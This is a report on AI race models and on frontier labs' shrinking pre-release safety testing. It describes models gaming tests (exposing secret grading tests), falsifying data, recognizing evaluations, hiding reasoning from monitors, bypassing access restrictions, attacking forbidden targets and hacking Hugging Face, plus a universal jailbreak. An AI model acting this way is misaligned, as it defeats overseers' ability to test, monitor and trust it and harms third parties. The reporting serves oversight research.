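Other scientists later redid many of the rushed structures and recovered most of the lost quality. Hill and Stein estimate this repeat work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. It was expensive because improving a structure usually means growing new crystals and starting again. Hill and Stein point out that rushing does much less harm when others can later add to the original work. An AI lab is sometimes in that easier position, because it can retrain a model it already sells or add a filter to it. But it can't undo an attack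 that someone has carried out with the model, or recall weights that other people have copied.

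## Does a race for short-lived rewards cut safety more than a race for one final prize?

The calculations of what a month of extra testing costs a lab assumed that its rivals wouldn't change their plans. In race models, several labs choose how much safety to give up for speed, and each lab's best choice depends on what the others do. Together, these models suggest that labs cut safety more deeply in a race for one final prize, while short-lived rewards lead to smaller cuts that recur with every release. But this result can reverse with assumptions that have little to do with the kind of reward, such as how much an accident would hurt the lab and whether labs can see each other cutting corners.

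### One prize for one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race with only a final prize, in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI works, where *e*, called enmity, measures how much a team minds losing.

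Suppose the teams don't know how capable anyone is, themselves included, and one of them lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning rather than losing is worth *se* to it. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has added *ε* to the chance of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when *se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so every team chooses

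*s* = *μ* / (*en*)

or complete safety if that number is above 1. When *μ* and *e* are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of one half, and the race ends in disaster half the time. With five teams the chance of disaster is 80%. A larger *μ* makes everyone safer, because differences in skill then outweigh the little that a team can gain by skimping.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowledge makes the race more dangerous. If all the teams know each other's capabilities, the strongest team needs only enough of a margin to beat the runner-up, so it takes big risks when the runner-up is close. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when *μ* is 2 and *e* is 1:

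| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams doesn't always raise the risk. If capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team rarely wins against many others. With *μ* at 5 and *e* at one half, going from two teams to five cuts the chance of disaster from 3% to 1.3%.

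The size of the prize doesn't appear in any of these formulas. Multiplying every payoff by ten changes nothing, because in a disaster a team loses exactly the prize it hoped to win. Teams cut safety because of *e*, the part of the prize that a team loses if someone else gets there first. So in this model, a lab that believes AGI will be worth trillions of dollars becomes reckless only if it also believes that a rival's success would leave it with little.

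A race for a short-lived lead resembles one with a low *e*, since the loser can win the next race. For two teams with *μ* at 1, lowering *e* from 1 to one half cuts the chance of disaster from 50% to zero. But the model covers only one race, in which the teams choose once and earn no income along the way, so it can't show how often labs would cut corners if the race never ended.

### A benefit every round and a prize at the finish

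*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) puts both kinds of reward into one model. Two teams race over *W* rounds. In each round they share a market benefit *b* in proportion to their speed, and the first to finish wins a prize *B*. A team that plays Safe bears a cost *c* and moves at speed 1. A team that plays Unsafe avoids that cost and moves at speed *v*, which is 1.5 in the main examples, but it risks a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. The chance of a setback is *p* times the share of rounds in which the team plays Unsafe. Unsafe teams may also be caught and lose that round's benefit.

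With *b* at 4, *c* at 1 and no chance of being caught, these are the earnings from one round, before any setback:

| | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Team plays Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Team plays Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

Within a round, Unsafe always earns more than Safe, and its only drawback is the risk of a setback. Han and colleagues then imagine a population of 100 teams that tend to copy whichever strategy earns more. Some teams always play Safe, some always play Unsafe, and others are conditionally safe, meaning they start with Safe and then copy what their rival did in the previous round.

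In a short race, the prize outweighs everything else. Safe play is better for the teams as a group when *p* is above 1 − 1/*v*, or 33%, but it spreads through the population only when *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*v*), or 78%. Between those values, teams play unsafely, although they would all earn more if they all played safely.

When the finish is further away, the same prize is worth less per round. Applying their payoff formulas to races of different lengths, with *B* at 10,000, shows when safe play survives:

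| Rounds to the finish | Prize per round, compared with market benefit | Safe is better for the teams if *p* is above | Conditionally safe play spreads if *p* is above | Always-safe play spreads if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 times | 34% | 77% | 78% |
| 1,000 | 2.5 times | 37% | 70% | 75% |
| 10,000 | a quarter | 45% | 44% | 68% |
| 100,000 | a fortieth | 49% | 28% | 64% |

The market benefit and the final prize are equal at 2,500 rounds. In longer races the market benefit dominates, and safe play survives at much lower levels of risk, but mostly for conditionally safe teams, which answer a rival's corner-cutting with their own. A longer race helps always-safe teams much less because they lose out to an unsafe rival in every round, while conditionally safe teams lose out only in the first.

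In very long races the mismatch reverses. When *p* is between 28% and 49%, conditionally safe play spreads even though the teams would earn more on average if they all took risks. Han and colleagues conclude that risk-taking should then be encouraged. But their model leaves out the people an unsafe AI system might harm, so this isn't an argument for shorter safety testing.

The likelihood of getting caught matters more in a long race than in a short one. In a short race, the speed gained by cutting corners decides the outcome, and losing one round's benefit is trivial next to the prize. In a long race, that extra speed hardly matters, and whether teams cut corners depends mostly on monitoring. When Han and colleagues let a setback hurt the rival as well, corner-cutting became more common in long races. If it hurts the rival as much as the team that caused it, conditionally safe play needs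 a *p* of 50% to spread, rather than 25%.

The market benefit only roughly represents a frontier model's revenue. Teams divide it anew every round, so a team that did well in one round keeps no customers for the next, and a team that fell behind has no old product losing value.

### When every lead is temporary

Economists have a simpler way to value a lead that someone will eventually take away. Joseph Schumpeter called the process creative destruction, and Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt built a formal theory of growth on it in 1992. Suppose a leader earns a profit of *π* a year, the interest rate is *r*, and in any short period there is a chance, at a yearly rate *λ*, that a rival replaces it. The return on owning the lead is then the profit minus the expected loss, *rV* = *π* − *λV*, so the lead is worth

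*V* = *π* / (*r* + *λ*)

At a 10% interest rate, a lead that earns $1.8 billion a year is worth about $5.1 billion if it lasts four years on average, and about $240 million if it lasts seven weeks, the median time at the top of Epoch AI's index. Faster replacement makes each lead worth less, so labs have less reason to take risks to win it.

To see what this does to safety, the fall in value has to go into a race model. Armstrong and colleagues assumed that a disaster costs a team only the prize. If it also costs the winning team a fixed amount *L*, such as damages and lost customers of its other products, the same balancing argument gives

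*s* = (*μ*(*V* + *L*)/*n* + *L*) / (*eV* + *L*)

With two teams, *μ* and *e* at 1 and *L* at $1 billion, the safety level rises as leads get shorter. The numbers are invented, but the pattern is informative:

| Average length of a lead | Value of a lead | Safety level | Chance of an accident per race | Races a year | Expected accidents a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four years | $5.1 billion | 0.66 | 34% | 0.25 | 0.08 |
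| Two years | $3.0 billion | 0.75 | 25% | 0.5 | 0.13 |
| One year | $1.6 billion | 0.88 | 12% | 1 | 0.12 |
| Seven weeks | $0.24 billion | 1 | 0% | 7.4 | 0 |

Each race gets safer as leads shorten, but there are more races, so the number of accidents per year rises before it falls. It reaches zero only because the $1 billion loss does not shrink with the value of the lead. If the lab loses only the model that caused an accident, *L* is zero and the safety level is one half whatever the lead is worth. Labs replacing each other every seven weeks would then have nearly four accidents a year, and a lab with a four-year lead would have one every eight years. Whether short-lived rewards are safer therefore depends heavily on whether an accident threatens the whole company or just the current product.

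Aghion and co-authors (2005) gave a reason why fast imitation might make labs race harder. Firms that are level compete their profits away, and a firm can escape by getting ahead. Suppose a clear leader earns $150 million a month, two level firms earn $60 million each, and a firm that is behind earns nothing. Getting ahead of a level rival is then worth $90 million a month. If a price war cuts the level firms' profits to $10 million each, getting ahead is worth $140 million. Competition has the opposite effect on a firm that is behind, because catching up is now worth only $10 million a month instead of $60 million. Together, the two effects produce an inverted U, in which more competition first speeds up innovation and then slows it down.

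If this is right, commoditization pushes labs of about equal quality to hurry and discourages labs that are far behind. This conflicts with the simple formula for *V*, which holds the leader's profit fixed and ignores what a lab would earn by staying level with its rivals. Aghion and co-authors studied the pace of innovation, not testing. A lab could respond to a price war by spending more on research and still test for as long as before.

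Zhang and Zhang simulated a race among four firms that start with equal market shares, in which one firm stops all research in the fifth year. Its share falls from 25% to almost nothing within three years. In another run, a firm that has fallen behind triples its research spending for four years but regains only part of its old position, because their equations make a lagging firm's models lose value faster.

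These results are simulated, and the figures are inconsistent. Zhang and Zhang report that the inactive firm's share shrank by 23% a year, but at that rate it would still be about 12% after three years. They calculate the 23% using a sensitivity to technical progress of 1.5, although their own calibration puts it at 2.8, which would give 36%. The model also doesn't include a choice about safety. It supports the idea that a lab can't stop developing models for long, but stopping development is a much bigger step than testing a finished model for another month.

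### Rivals who meet again

Labs that expect to compete for years can punish each other for cutting corners. Suppose two labs each earn $300 million from a release when both test fully. A lab that rushes alone earns $400 million, and its rival $200 million. If both rush, accidents and repairs bring each of them down to $250 million. Rushing once gains $100 million. If the other lab then rushes every time from the next release on, it costs $50 million per release. Let *q* be the weight a lab puts on the next release compared with this one. Testing fully is worthwhile for both as long as

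100 ≤ 50 · *q* / (1 − *q*)

which means *q* must be at least two-thirds. At 10% interest and a release every two months, the interest alone barely matters, so the labs can keep to full testing if each thinks the chance of the race ending before the next release is below about 32%. If they think the next model has an even chance of settling the race for good, the arrangement collapses, even before anyone counts the prize. Short-lived rewards have the advantage here, since there is always another release in which to retaliate, and quick replacement brings it sooner.

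The argument shows only that restraint is possible. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) works out a much fuller version with no final prize. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a full stop to maximum speed. Each firm's profit rises with its own capability at a rate *α* and falls with its rival's at a rate *β*. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and institutions, advances at a fixed fraction *g* of the maximum speed. Whenever the more capable firm is above the threshold, there is a chance of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits, and that chance never falls as the firm moves further above the threshold.

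When the risk is low, racing is an equilibrium (neither firm gains by changing its behaviour alone), and firms that start level can't sustain a permanent slowdown. When the risk is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and firms slow down without government intervention. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. Faster progress in safety widens the range of risk in which slowing down works, but even very fast progress doesn't rule out racing.

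Firms find it hard to stop racing because the danger depends only on the more capable firm. If two firms are equally capable and one pauses while the other continues, the one that pauses loses profit without reducing the risk.

Rewards are shorter-lived when *β* is higher, because *β* is the rate at which a rival's progress destroys the value of a firm's own models. Fudenberg and Koh design their slowdown strategy for cases in which two level firms at the safety threshold would earn at least as much by keeping pace with the threshold as by racing forever. That requires a yearly disaster risk, averaged in a particular way over the race, of at least (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). If safety advances at half the maximum speed (*g* = 0.5) and *α* − *β* is 10% a year, the risk has to be at least 5% a year. If rivals erode each other's profits faster, so that *α* − *β* is only 2%, a risk of 1% is enough.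 Rapid loss of value therefore strengthens the case for a joint slowdown by making racing together less rewarding, but it does not reduce *α*, which is what a firm gains by breaking away.

The firms in this model observe each other's progress immediately. When Fudenberg and Koh instead let a firm hide new capabilities until it deploys them, slowing down became harder to sustain, because a firm that cheats can build up a lead before its rival can see it and respond. Knowing what rivals are doing therefore helps labs sustain a slowdown in a continuing race, whereas Armstrong and colleagues found that in a single race, knowing that a rival is close encourages recklessness.

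The model also has no testing stage. Firms choose how fast to develop, and safety improves independently of that choice, so a result about slowing development applies to the length of testing only if testing is what slows development. The model covers only disasters that end the whole business, not smaller accidents, which give a firm less reason to hold back.

### How people play the race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people played a version of Han and colleagues' game in pairs. Choosing Unsafe moved a player 1.5 steps, and choosing Safe moved a player one. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. Players who won or tied could lose everything if they had often chosen Unsafe, and the maximum chance of this was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

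The results did not support the hypotheses that Fernández Domingos and Han registered in advance. People facing a 90% maximum risk chose Unsafe about as often as those facing 60%, and a separate test of their appetite for risk didn't predict their choices. The clearest pattern, found in later exploratory analysis, was that the odds of a player choosing Unsafe were nearly twice as high when the opponent had just done so. Roughly the same conditional behaviour keeps long races safe in Han and colleagues' model, but it can also keep them unsafe once someone has chosen Unsafe.

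The result in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were ahead chose Unsafe less often, but the effect was statistically significant only when the analysis controlled for each player's first move (*p* = 0.048, against 0.113 without it). The result fits the prediction of Bobtcheff and colleagues that the slower researcher hurries. It fits less well with escape competition, in which firms that are behind have the least to gain, though in the experiment a player who caught up could still win the whole prize.

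All the pairs played for the same mixture of round-by-round payoffs and a final prize, so the experiment can't show which of the two caused the corner-cutting. Also, unlike a lab that releases a dangerous model and comes second, a player who finished behind escaped the setback however many risks they had taken. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extended the game to more than two companies and had language models play it. The models followed more extreme policies than people did, so they are a poor substitute for human players.

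### More labs, and both rewards at once

More competitors usually make a final-prize race less safe. In Han and colleagues' short race, the risk at which safe play spreads rises from 78% with two teams to 94% with five, because a bigger group is more likely to include one unsafe team that wins. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a related result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who showed that splitting an industry's fixed resources among more developers shifts them towards speed.

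In the long race, if unsafe teams have no chance of being caught, conditionally safe play spreads whenever *p* is above *c*/*b*, the cost of safety divided by the market benefit. This threshold doesn't depend on the number of teams. But in a larger group, one team playing Unsafe is enough to make all the conditionally safe teams do the same. With more labs, each lead is also likely to be shorter and so worth less.

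Competition can raise safety where customers notice it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models firms that build products on one provider's language model. Competing firms generally invest more in safety than they would if they coordinated to maximize their joint profit, though competition also reduces the profits that fund this investment. These firms are the labs' customers and aren't racing to train models themselves. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition should also encourage AI companies to prevent many kinds of accident, because safety is part of the quality buyers pay for. This doesn't hold for rare catastrophes, because buyers can't tell from using a product whether its developer has taken precautions against them.

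| | One final prize | A series of short-lived rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the stake | Whatever a lab loses if a rival wins, possibly everything | Profit divided by interest plus replacement rate, so smaller when replacement is faster |
| Frequency of corner-cutting | Deep cuts in the deciding race | Smaller cuts, repeated at each release; the yearly total can be higher or lower |
| Chance of coming back after losing | None | Real, though laggards recover only partly in Zhang and Zhang's simulation |
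| Cooperation through repeated play | Breaks down as the finish gets close | Possible if labs see each other's cuts and expect to go on competing |
| Effect of more competitors | Usually more dangerous | Smaller stakes per lead, but harder to keep everyone in line; safer where customers can judge safety |

Some of the pressure to race would exist under either kind of reward. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* divides the pressure to race into impatience, the danger each lab imposes on the others but ignores, and the contest itself. Replacing a final prize with a series of temporary leads changes the contest, but it doesn't make labs take into account the danger they impose on others.

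A lab can also face both rewards at once. In Han and colleagues' model, the relative weight of the two depends on how many rounds remain. If a lab halves its estimate of the distance to AGI, the final prize counts twice as much in each round, even if the lab's sales haven't changed. Two labs with the same revenue could therefore have different incentives. The one that expects a distant finish has reason to match a rival's restraint, while the one that expects to finish soon does better to take advantage of it.

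## How much testing do models now get before release?

OpenAI's testers had months with GPT-4 in 2023, and several outside groups now get days. But the decline hasn't been steady, and the number of days may not reflect how much testing took place. Race models can help predict when labs will cut corners, but they don't measure how long labs test. That evidence comes from staff who talked to newspapers, system cards (the documents labs publish with a model to report its tests and risks), and outside groups that tried models before release.

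A single model can have several test windows. During training, a lab saves copies of the model, called checkpoints. It may test early checkpoints for months, spend a week testing the near-final version, and lend that version to an outside group for three days. A newspaper could accurately report any of these periods as the model's testing time.

### OpenAI from GPT-4 to o3

Testers had up to six months with GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*, which summarizes a Financial Times investigation. Two months in, they found dangerous capabilities that a one-week test would probably have missed. But later testers knew from those discoveries what to look for, so checking the next model for the same dangers could take less time.

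GPT-4o, launched in May 2024, was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework, its rules for judging whether a model could help cause a catastrophe. The Washington Post reported that testers squeezed these evaluations into a single week to meet the launch date OpenAI's leaders had chosen. The company had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. Three people described the pressure to the Post anonymously, and one of them said OpenAI "basically failed at the process".

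A member of the preparedness team, also anonymous, told the Post that a week was enough to complete the tests, but that the timing had been "squeezed" and the team didn't want to repeat it. The team had rehearsed for weeks and had human evaluators ready in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. If the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI planned to launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team still warned the advisory group, which reviews test results for OpenAI's leaders, that it would have little time to analyze them. A spokesperson said that OpenAI hadn't cut corners and would allow more time in future.

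"One week" is a fair description of GPT-4o's formal catastrophe tests, but other testing of the model took much longer. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* describes more than 100 outside red-teamers (people who try to make a model misbehave) who worked on successive snapshots from early March to late June 2024. They started about two months before the launch and continued for weeks after it.

In April 2025, days before OpenAI released its reasoning model o3, the Financial Times reported that the company's testing had shrunk again. JikGuard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025) says the newspaper's eight sources were OpenAI staff or outside testers, who had "just days" for evaluations that would normally get several months. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) adds that they also had fewer resources. Windows Central quotes one person who knew the o3 tests, who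 said OpenAI had tested more thoroughly when the technology mattered less and called the push for a faster release reckless.

The sources also complained about tests that OpenAI had skipped. A lab can learn what a determined criminal could get out of a model by fine-tuning it, or giving it extra training, on a dangerous subject such as virology. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. OpenAI's safety report on o3-mini, for example, included a fine-tuned result for GPT-4o but none for any newer model. A former technical employee also criticized OpenAI for testing checkpoints and then training them further, because the public gets a different model from the one tested.

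OpenAI did not dispute that its testing windows had shortened, but said that automation had made testing faster, that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models, and that no standard requires fine-tuning tests. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation could explain a shorter window, but it doesn't address the complaint about fine-tuning, because skipping a test doesn't make testing more efficient. Accounts from eight people with direct knowledge are good evidence that the windows shrank, but outsiders can't check as easily how much less the testers learned.

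### OpenAI since GPT-5

Four months after that report, METR, an American nonprofit that measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks on their own, received GPT-5 four weeks before its August 2025 release. METR still did not assess the model's alignment (whether it pursues the goals its makers intend), its usefulness for making weapons, or its ability to persuade people.

The next spring, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested the safeguards on GPT-5.5. After six hours of expert work, it found a universal jailbreak, a method of getting past a model's refusals that works across many kinds of request. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, and said its own outside testers had confirmed that the launch version blocked every serious cyber jailbreak they had verified. But AISI could not properly test the final version, as Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of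 government evals* points out, so it couldn't tell whether OpenAI had fixed the weakness.

METR (2026) had better access to GPT-5.6 Sol, which it reported on in June. OpenAI supplied the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version, and the model's full chain of thought, the text a reasoning model writes before it answers. METR does not say how long it had access. It tried to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task, measured in a skilled person's hours, that a model completes half the time. But Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, Sol hid code in its draft answers that exposed the secret tests used for marking.

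The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (the usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | – |

METR considers none of these robust. It still judged that Sol wasn't far ahead of other models, based on the long-term trend and on scores OpenAI had shared. Running the same tasks for more days would have narrowed the intervals but wouldn't have settled how to count the cheating.

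METR also worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any that depended on confidential information. METR therefore warns the public not to rely on its evaluation as formal oversight.

Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception and sabotage, had three days with a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra and could see its chain of thought on two of them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra wrote about being tested in 41% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 51% at the highest. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment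 either way, given this awareness and the short testing time. Apollo also lacked access to Sol's chain of thought, so it had to compare Astra's awareness with that of the older GPT-5.5.

AISI had limited time too, and could not finish testing how well people could monitor Astra when it works through many steps with software tools. It found that Astra could follow instructions about the form of its chain of thought in 93% of samples, against 48% for Sol, and could solve much harder mathematics without writing any reasoning down. Both abilities might help a model hide its intentions from a monitor that reads its reasoning. AISI made no claim about whether Astra could evade monitors, but OpenAI had tested this and found that Astra sometimes could when told to try.

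OpenAI's testing period was much longer than Apollo's. On 7 August, Reuters reported that OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the most dangerous level of cyber capability in its framework. The release began on 3 September, so OpenAI had been evaluating the model for at least 27 days before its release. Some of the testing also happened earlier in the process than before. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview*, Astra had to pass alignment tests before staff could use it.

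### Anthropic and the Claude Opus models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, reports equally short testing windows for outsiders. AISI spent three working days testing an early snapshot for signs that the model would sabotage AI safety research. It found none, and later confirmed that its findings seemed representative of the final model. But it warned that a model might sabotage research very rarely, or only when it expected to get away with it. When asked which of two conversations was a test, Opus 4.6 chose correctly 80% of the time, up from 72% for Opus 4.5. Yet it mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3% of interactions in AISI's tests, down from 11%, which left AISI with less written evidence of when the model suspected a test.

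Apollo received one checkpoint of the model on 24 January and another on 26 January. Anthropic published the model's system card by 6 February, so Apollo had less than two weeks for testing. It saw no egregious misbehavior, but the model wrote so often about being tested that Apollo would have needed new experiments to learn much. Apollo gave no formal assessment because those experiments would have taken a significant amount of time. Anthropic says in the card that readers should not treat Apollo's work as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

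Time pressure affected Anthropic's own tests as well. Anthropic says its staff used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software that tested it, analyze the results and fix problems "under time pressure". A model with harmful goals could in principle use that work to distort its own results. Anthropic thought the risk insignificant this time, partly because it doesn't expect its training methods to produce such goals and partly because it had found no evidence of them. But some of the evidence came from tests that the model had helped maintain, which weakens the second reason. Anthropic warned that if development timelines stay compressed, teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

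Anthropic also published one safety document for Opus 4.6 after customers had the model. Opus 4.6 had come so close to Anthropic's limits for automated AI research that the company could no longer use benchmarks to rule out the next danger level. It relied instead mainly on qualitative judgments and a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher. As a further safeguard, Anthropic wrote a report on the risk that the model would sabotage its work, which it published on 10 February. METR (2026) then reviewed that report, using evidence that included the public system card and METR's own measurements.

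In *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic was now releasing a model every month or two and giving outsiders only days for testing. He expected he would have supported the release if Anthropic had tested the model properly. His complaint was about the process, so it applies even if the model turns out to be harmless.

| Model and release | Tester | Reported time | Version tested | What stayed open |
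|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | OpenAI's testers | Up to six months | – | – |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | OpenAI's preparedness team | One week | Launch model | Little time to analyze results |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Over 100 outside red-teamers | Early March to late June | Successive snapshots | Some testing continued after launch |
| o3, April 2025 | OpenAI staff and outsiders | Days | Checkpoints close to final, by OpenAI's account | What fine-tuning could add |
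| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Four weeks | – | Alignment and misuse, which it didn't assess |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI | Three working days | Early snapshot | Rare or well-hidden sabotage |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Apollo | Under two weeks | Two checkpoints | Alignment; no formal assessment |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | AISI | Six hours to a jailbreak; total – | Safeguards before the final changes | Whether the final safeguards worked |
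| GPT-5.6 Sol, summer 2026 | METR | – | Final checkpoint | A reliable time horizon |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Apollo | Three days | Near-final | Alignment |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | AISI | Limited; length – | – | Whether it can evade monitors in practice |

These windows all come from OpenAI and Anthropic, so they can't show whether Google DeepMind or xAI tests for longer. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* names xAI among the companies that have given METR access, but that is little evidence of how long or thorough any test was. METR also lists evaluations of V3 and R1, from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, in February and March 2025 with no company involvement. Without early access, outsiders can't start testing until a model is public.

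### Can fewer days hold as much testing?

OpenAI's reply about automation is strong. In its automated audit of Opus 4.6, Anthropic used an older Claude model to conduct and score about 2,400 investigations. It then ran 20 automated auditors at once, had a model choose 20 new leads from their findings, and repeated this about 50 times. The auditors found that Opus 4.6 reliably refused plain requests for illegal drug recipes but sometimes answered when the request used molecular formulas or looked like an exam question. A human team would struggle to follow up about 1,000 leads in the time outsiders had with the model.

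Large numbers of runs matter most for rare behavior. Astra falsified data in 0.17% of Apollo's runs. If each run has that chance, the probability of seeing it at least once in *n* runs is

1 − (1 − 0.0017)^*n*

With 100 runs, a tester would have about a 16% chance of catching it, and with 10,000 runs the tester would be almost certain to. Apollo did all this within three days, so its testing window was large when measured by the number of runs.

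But more runs don't help when the model recognizes the test. If Astra behaves well because it suspects that someone is watching, another 10,000 runs will produce the same misleading result more precisely. Testers then need a better test, and designing one takes staff time. More runs don't answer questions about OpenAI's internal monitoring either. METR argues that outsiders need deep access to a lab's systems to check whether a model has learned to evade the lab's monitors, and a traditional pre-release test doesn't give them that access.

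Automation also speeds up only the work that machines can do. To cut testing from 26 weeks to one, a lab would have to automate, overlap or move earlier at least 25 weeks of work, or 96% of the total. If a fifth of the work depends on people and can't overlap with the rest, testing will take at least about five weeks, however fast the machines are.

Starting tests on earlier checkpoints partly avoids that limit. Anthropic tested several snapshots of Opus 4.6 for dangerous abilities, including versions without safety training, and cautiously used the highest score from any snapshot. Early testing works less well for behavior that changes late in training. OpenAI found that Astra's control over its own chain of thought grew during reinforcement learning, so a test of an early snapshot would have understated how hard the final model is to monitor.

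A lab can also argue that a small upgrade needs fewer tests. Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.8 was no more capable than Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model it had already assessed. That is a sensible reason to skip some tests if the stronger model's risks were acceptable for the same kind of release. But Anthropic reports that without safeguards, Opus 4.8 was somewhat better than its predecessor on most cyber tests. It was also the second upgrade since Opus 4.6, and two modest upgrades can add up to a large one. To catch this, labs can compare each version with the last one they tested in full, as well as with the previous release.

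### Evidence that would settle it

Readers could tell faster testing from less testing if labs published when each team received each checkpoint, which planned tests the team didn't finish, and what the lab changed because of the results. Staff hours would help too, since machine time can grow while people spend less time reading results.

Overlap between separate teams would give a rough measure of what both missed. Ecologists use the same method to count animals. If one team finds *a* problems, a second finds *b*, and *m* appear on both lists, the total number of problems is roughly

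*N* ≈ *ab* / *m*

If a lab's own team finds 20 problems, an outside team finds 10, and five are the same, the estimated total is about 40, of which the two teams have found 25. If nine are the same, the estimated total is about 22, of which they have found 21. The estimate assumes that the teams work independently and that all problems are equally easy to find. Both teams tend to find the easy ones, so the true number of missed problems is probably higher. Comparing estimates from testing windows of different lengths could show whether testers miss more when they have less time.

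For now, the best available evidence is what testers learned after a release. OpenAI built one of its Astra tests after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation in July. The test gives a model extremely hard hacking problems and leaves a second, forbidden target within reach. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market, mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55% of cases when OpenAI removed its production safeguards, while Astra never did. In another new test, Sol looked for a way around a warning or access restriction in 64% of cases, and Astra in 19%.

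These results revealed serious problems in a model that had already been through its release process, but a longer testing window might not have caught them, because OpenAI learned what to test for only from the incident. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents had probably carried it out. This weakens a reassurance METR offered in June. METR thought OpenAI's openness about Sol's cheating and other misbehavior suggested that OpenAI would notice worse tendencies too.

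Some questions about Astra were still open at its release. AISI had put it in simulated hacking challenges where internet access seemed to be on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets, such as inserting harmful code into software that other people use. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it took such actions in 2 of 500 runs. Astra tried to ask the user for permission 81% of the time, but 27% of the time it went ahead after only automated replies, sometimes after noting in its chain of thought that they were automated. It also often suspected that the setting was fake, and when OpenAI published the card, AISI was still running experiments to learn whether that explained its behavior.

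OpenAI also revised the Astra card. Six days after publication, it added that finding no failures in its alignment tests doesn't show that the model is reliable elsewhere. On 22 September it corrected health scores that came from a misconfigured evaluation. Anthropic likewise corrected small errors in the Opus 4.6 card within days. Such corrections may be signs of haste, but labs can make them only if they check their published results.

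Apollo's work on Opus 4.6 is the clearest evidence that a lack of time limited testing. Apollo knew why its results were inconclusive and what kind of experiments it needed, but could not fit them in before the release.

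## Which safety costs recur with every new model?

The experiments that Apollo had no time for were specific to Opus 4.6, but labs can reuse other safety work from one version to the next. If most of the work carries over, frequent releases add little to a lab's safety costs. Otherwise, a model that sells for six months needs as much safety work as one that sells for two years.

### The work behind one release

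Dangerous-capability tests measure whether a model could help someone build a weapon, break into computers or automate AI research. A lab can reuse the questions and software until models answer almost all the questions correctly, and then its staff have to write harder ones. The lab can reuse old results only when the new model is weaker than one it has already cleared for the same kind of release, which is how Anthropic justified testing Opus 4.8 less.

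Testers underestimate a model's danger if they don't draw out its full ability. This step, called elicitation, includes finding good instructions, giving the model tools and keeping the best of several attempts. Models respond differently, so testers have to repeat much of this work for each new one. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) admitted that some of its evaluations before October 2024 lacked basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason before it answers, but thought it unlikely that it had badly underestimated its models. These techniques need little computing, so the testers were probably short of time or attention rather than money.

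Alignment tests may lose their usefulness fastest, because newer models are better at recognizing them. In its draft prospectus, Anthropic calls this awareness a "significant limitation" on its ability to assess safety, according to *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026).

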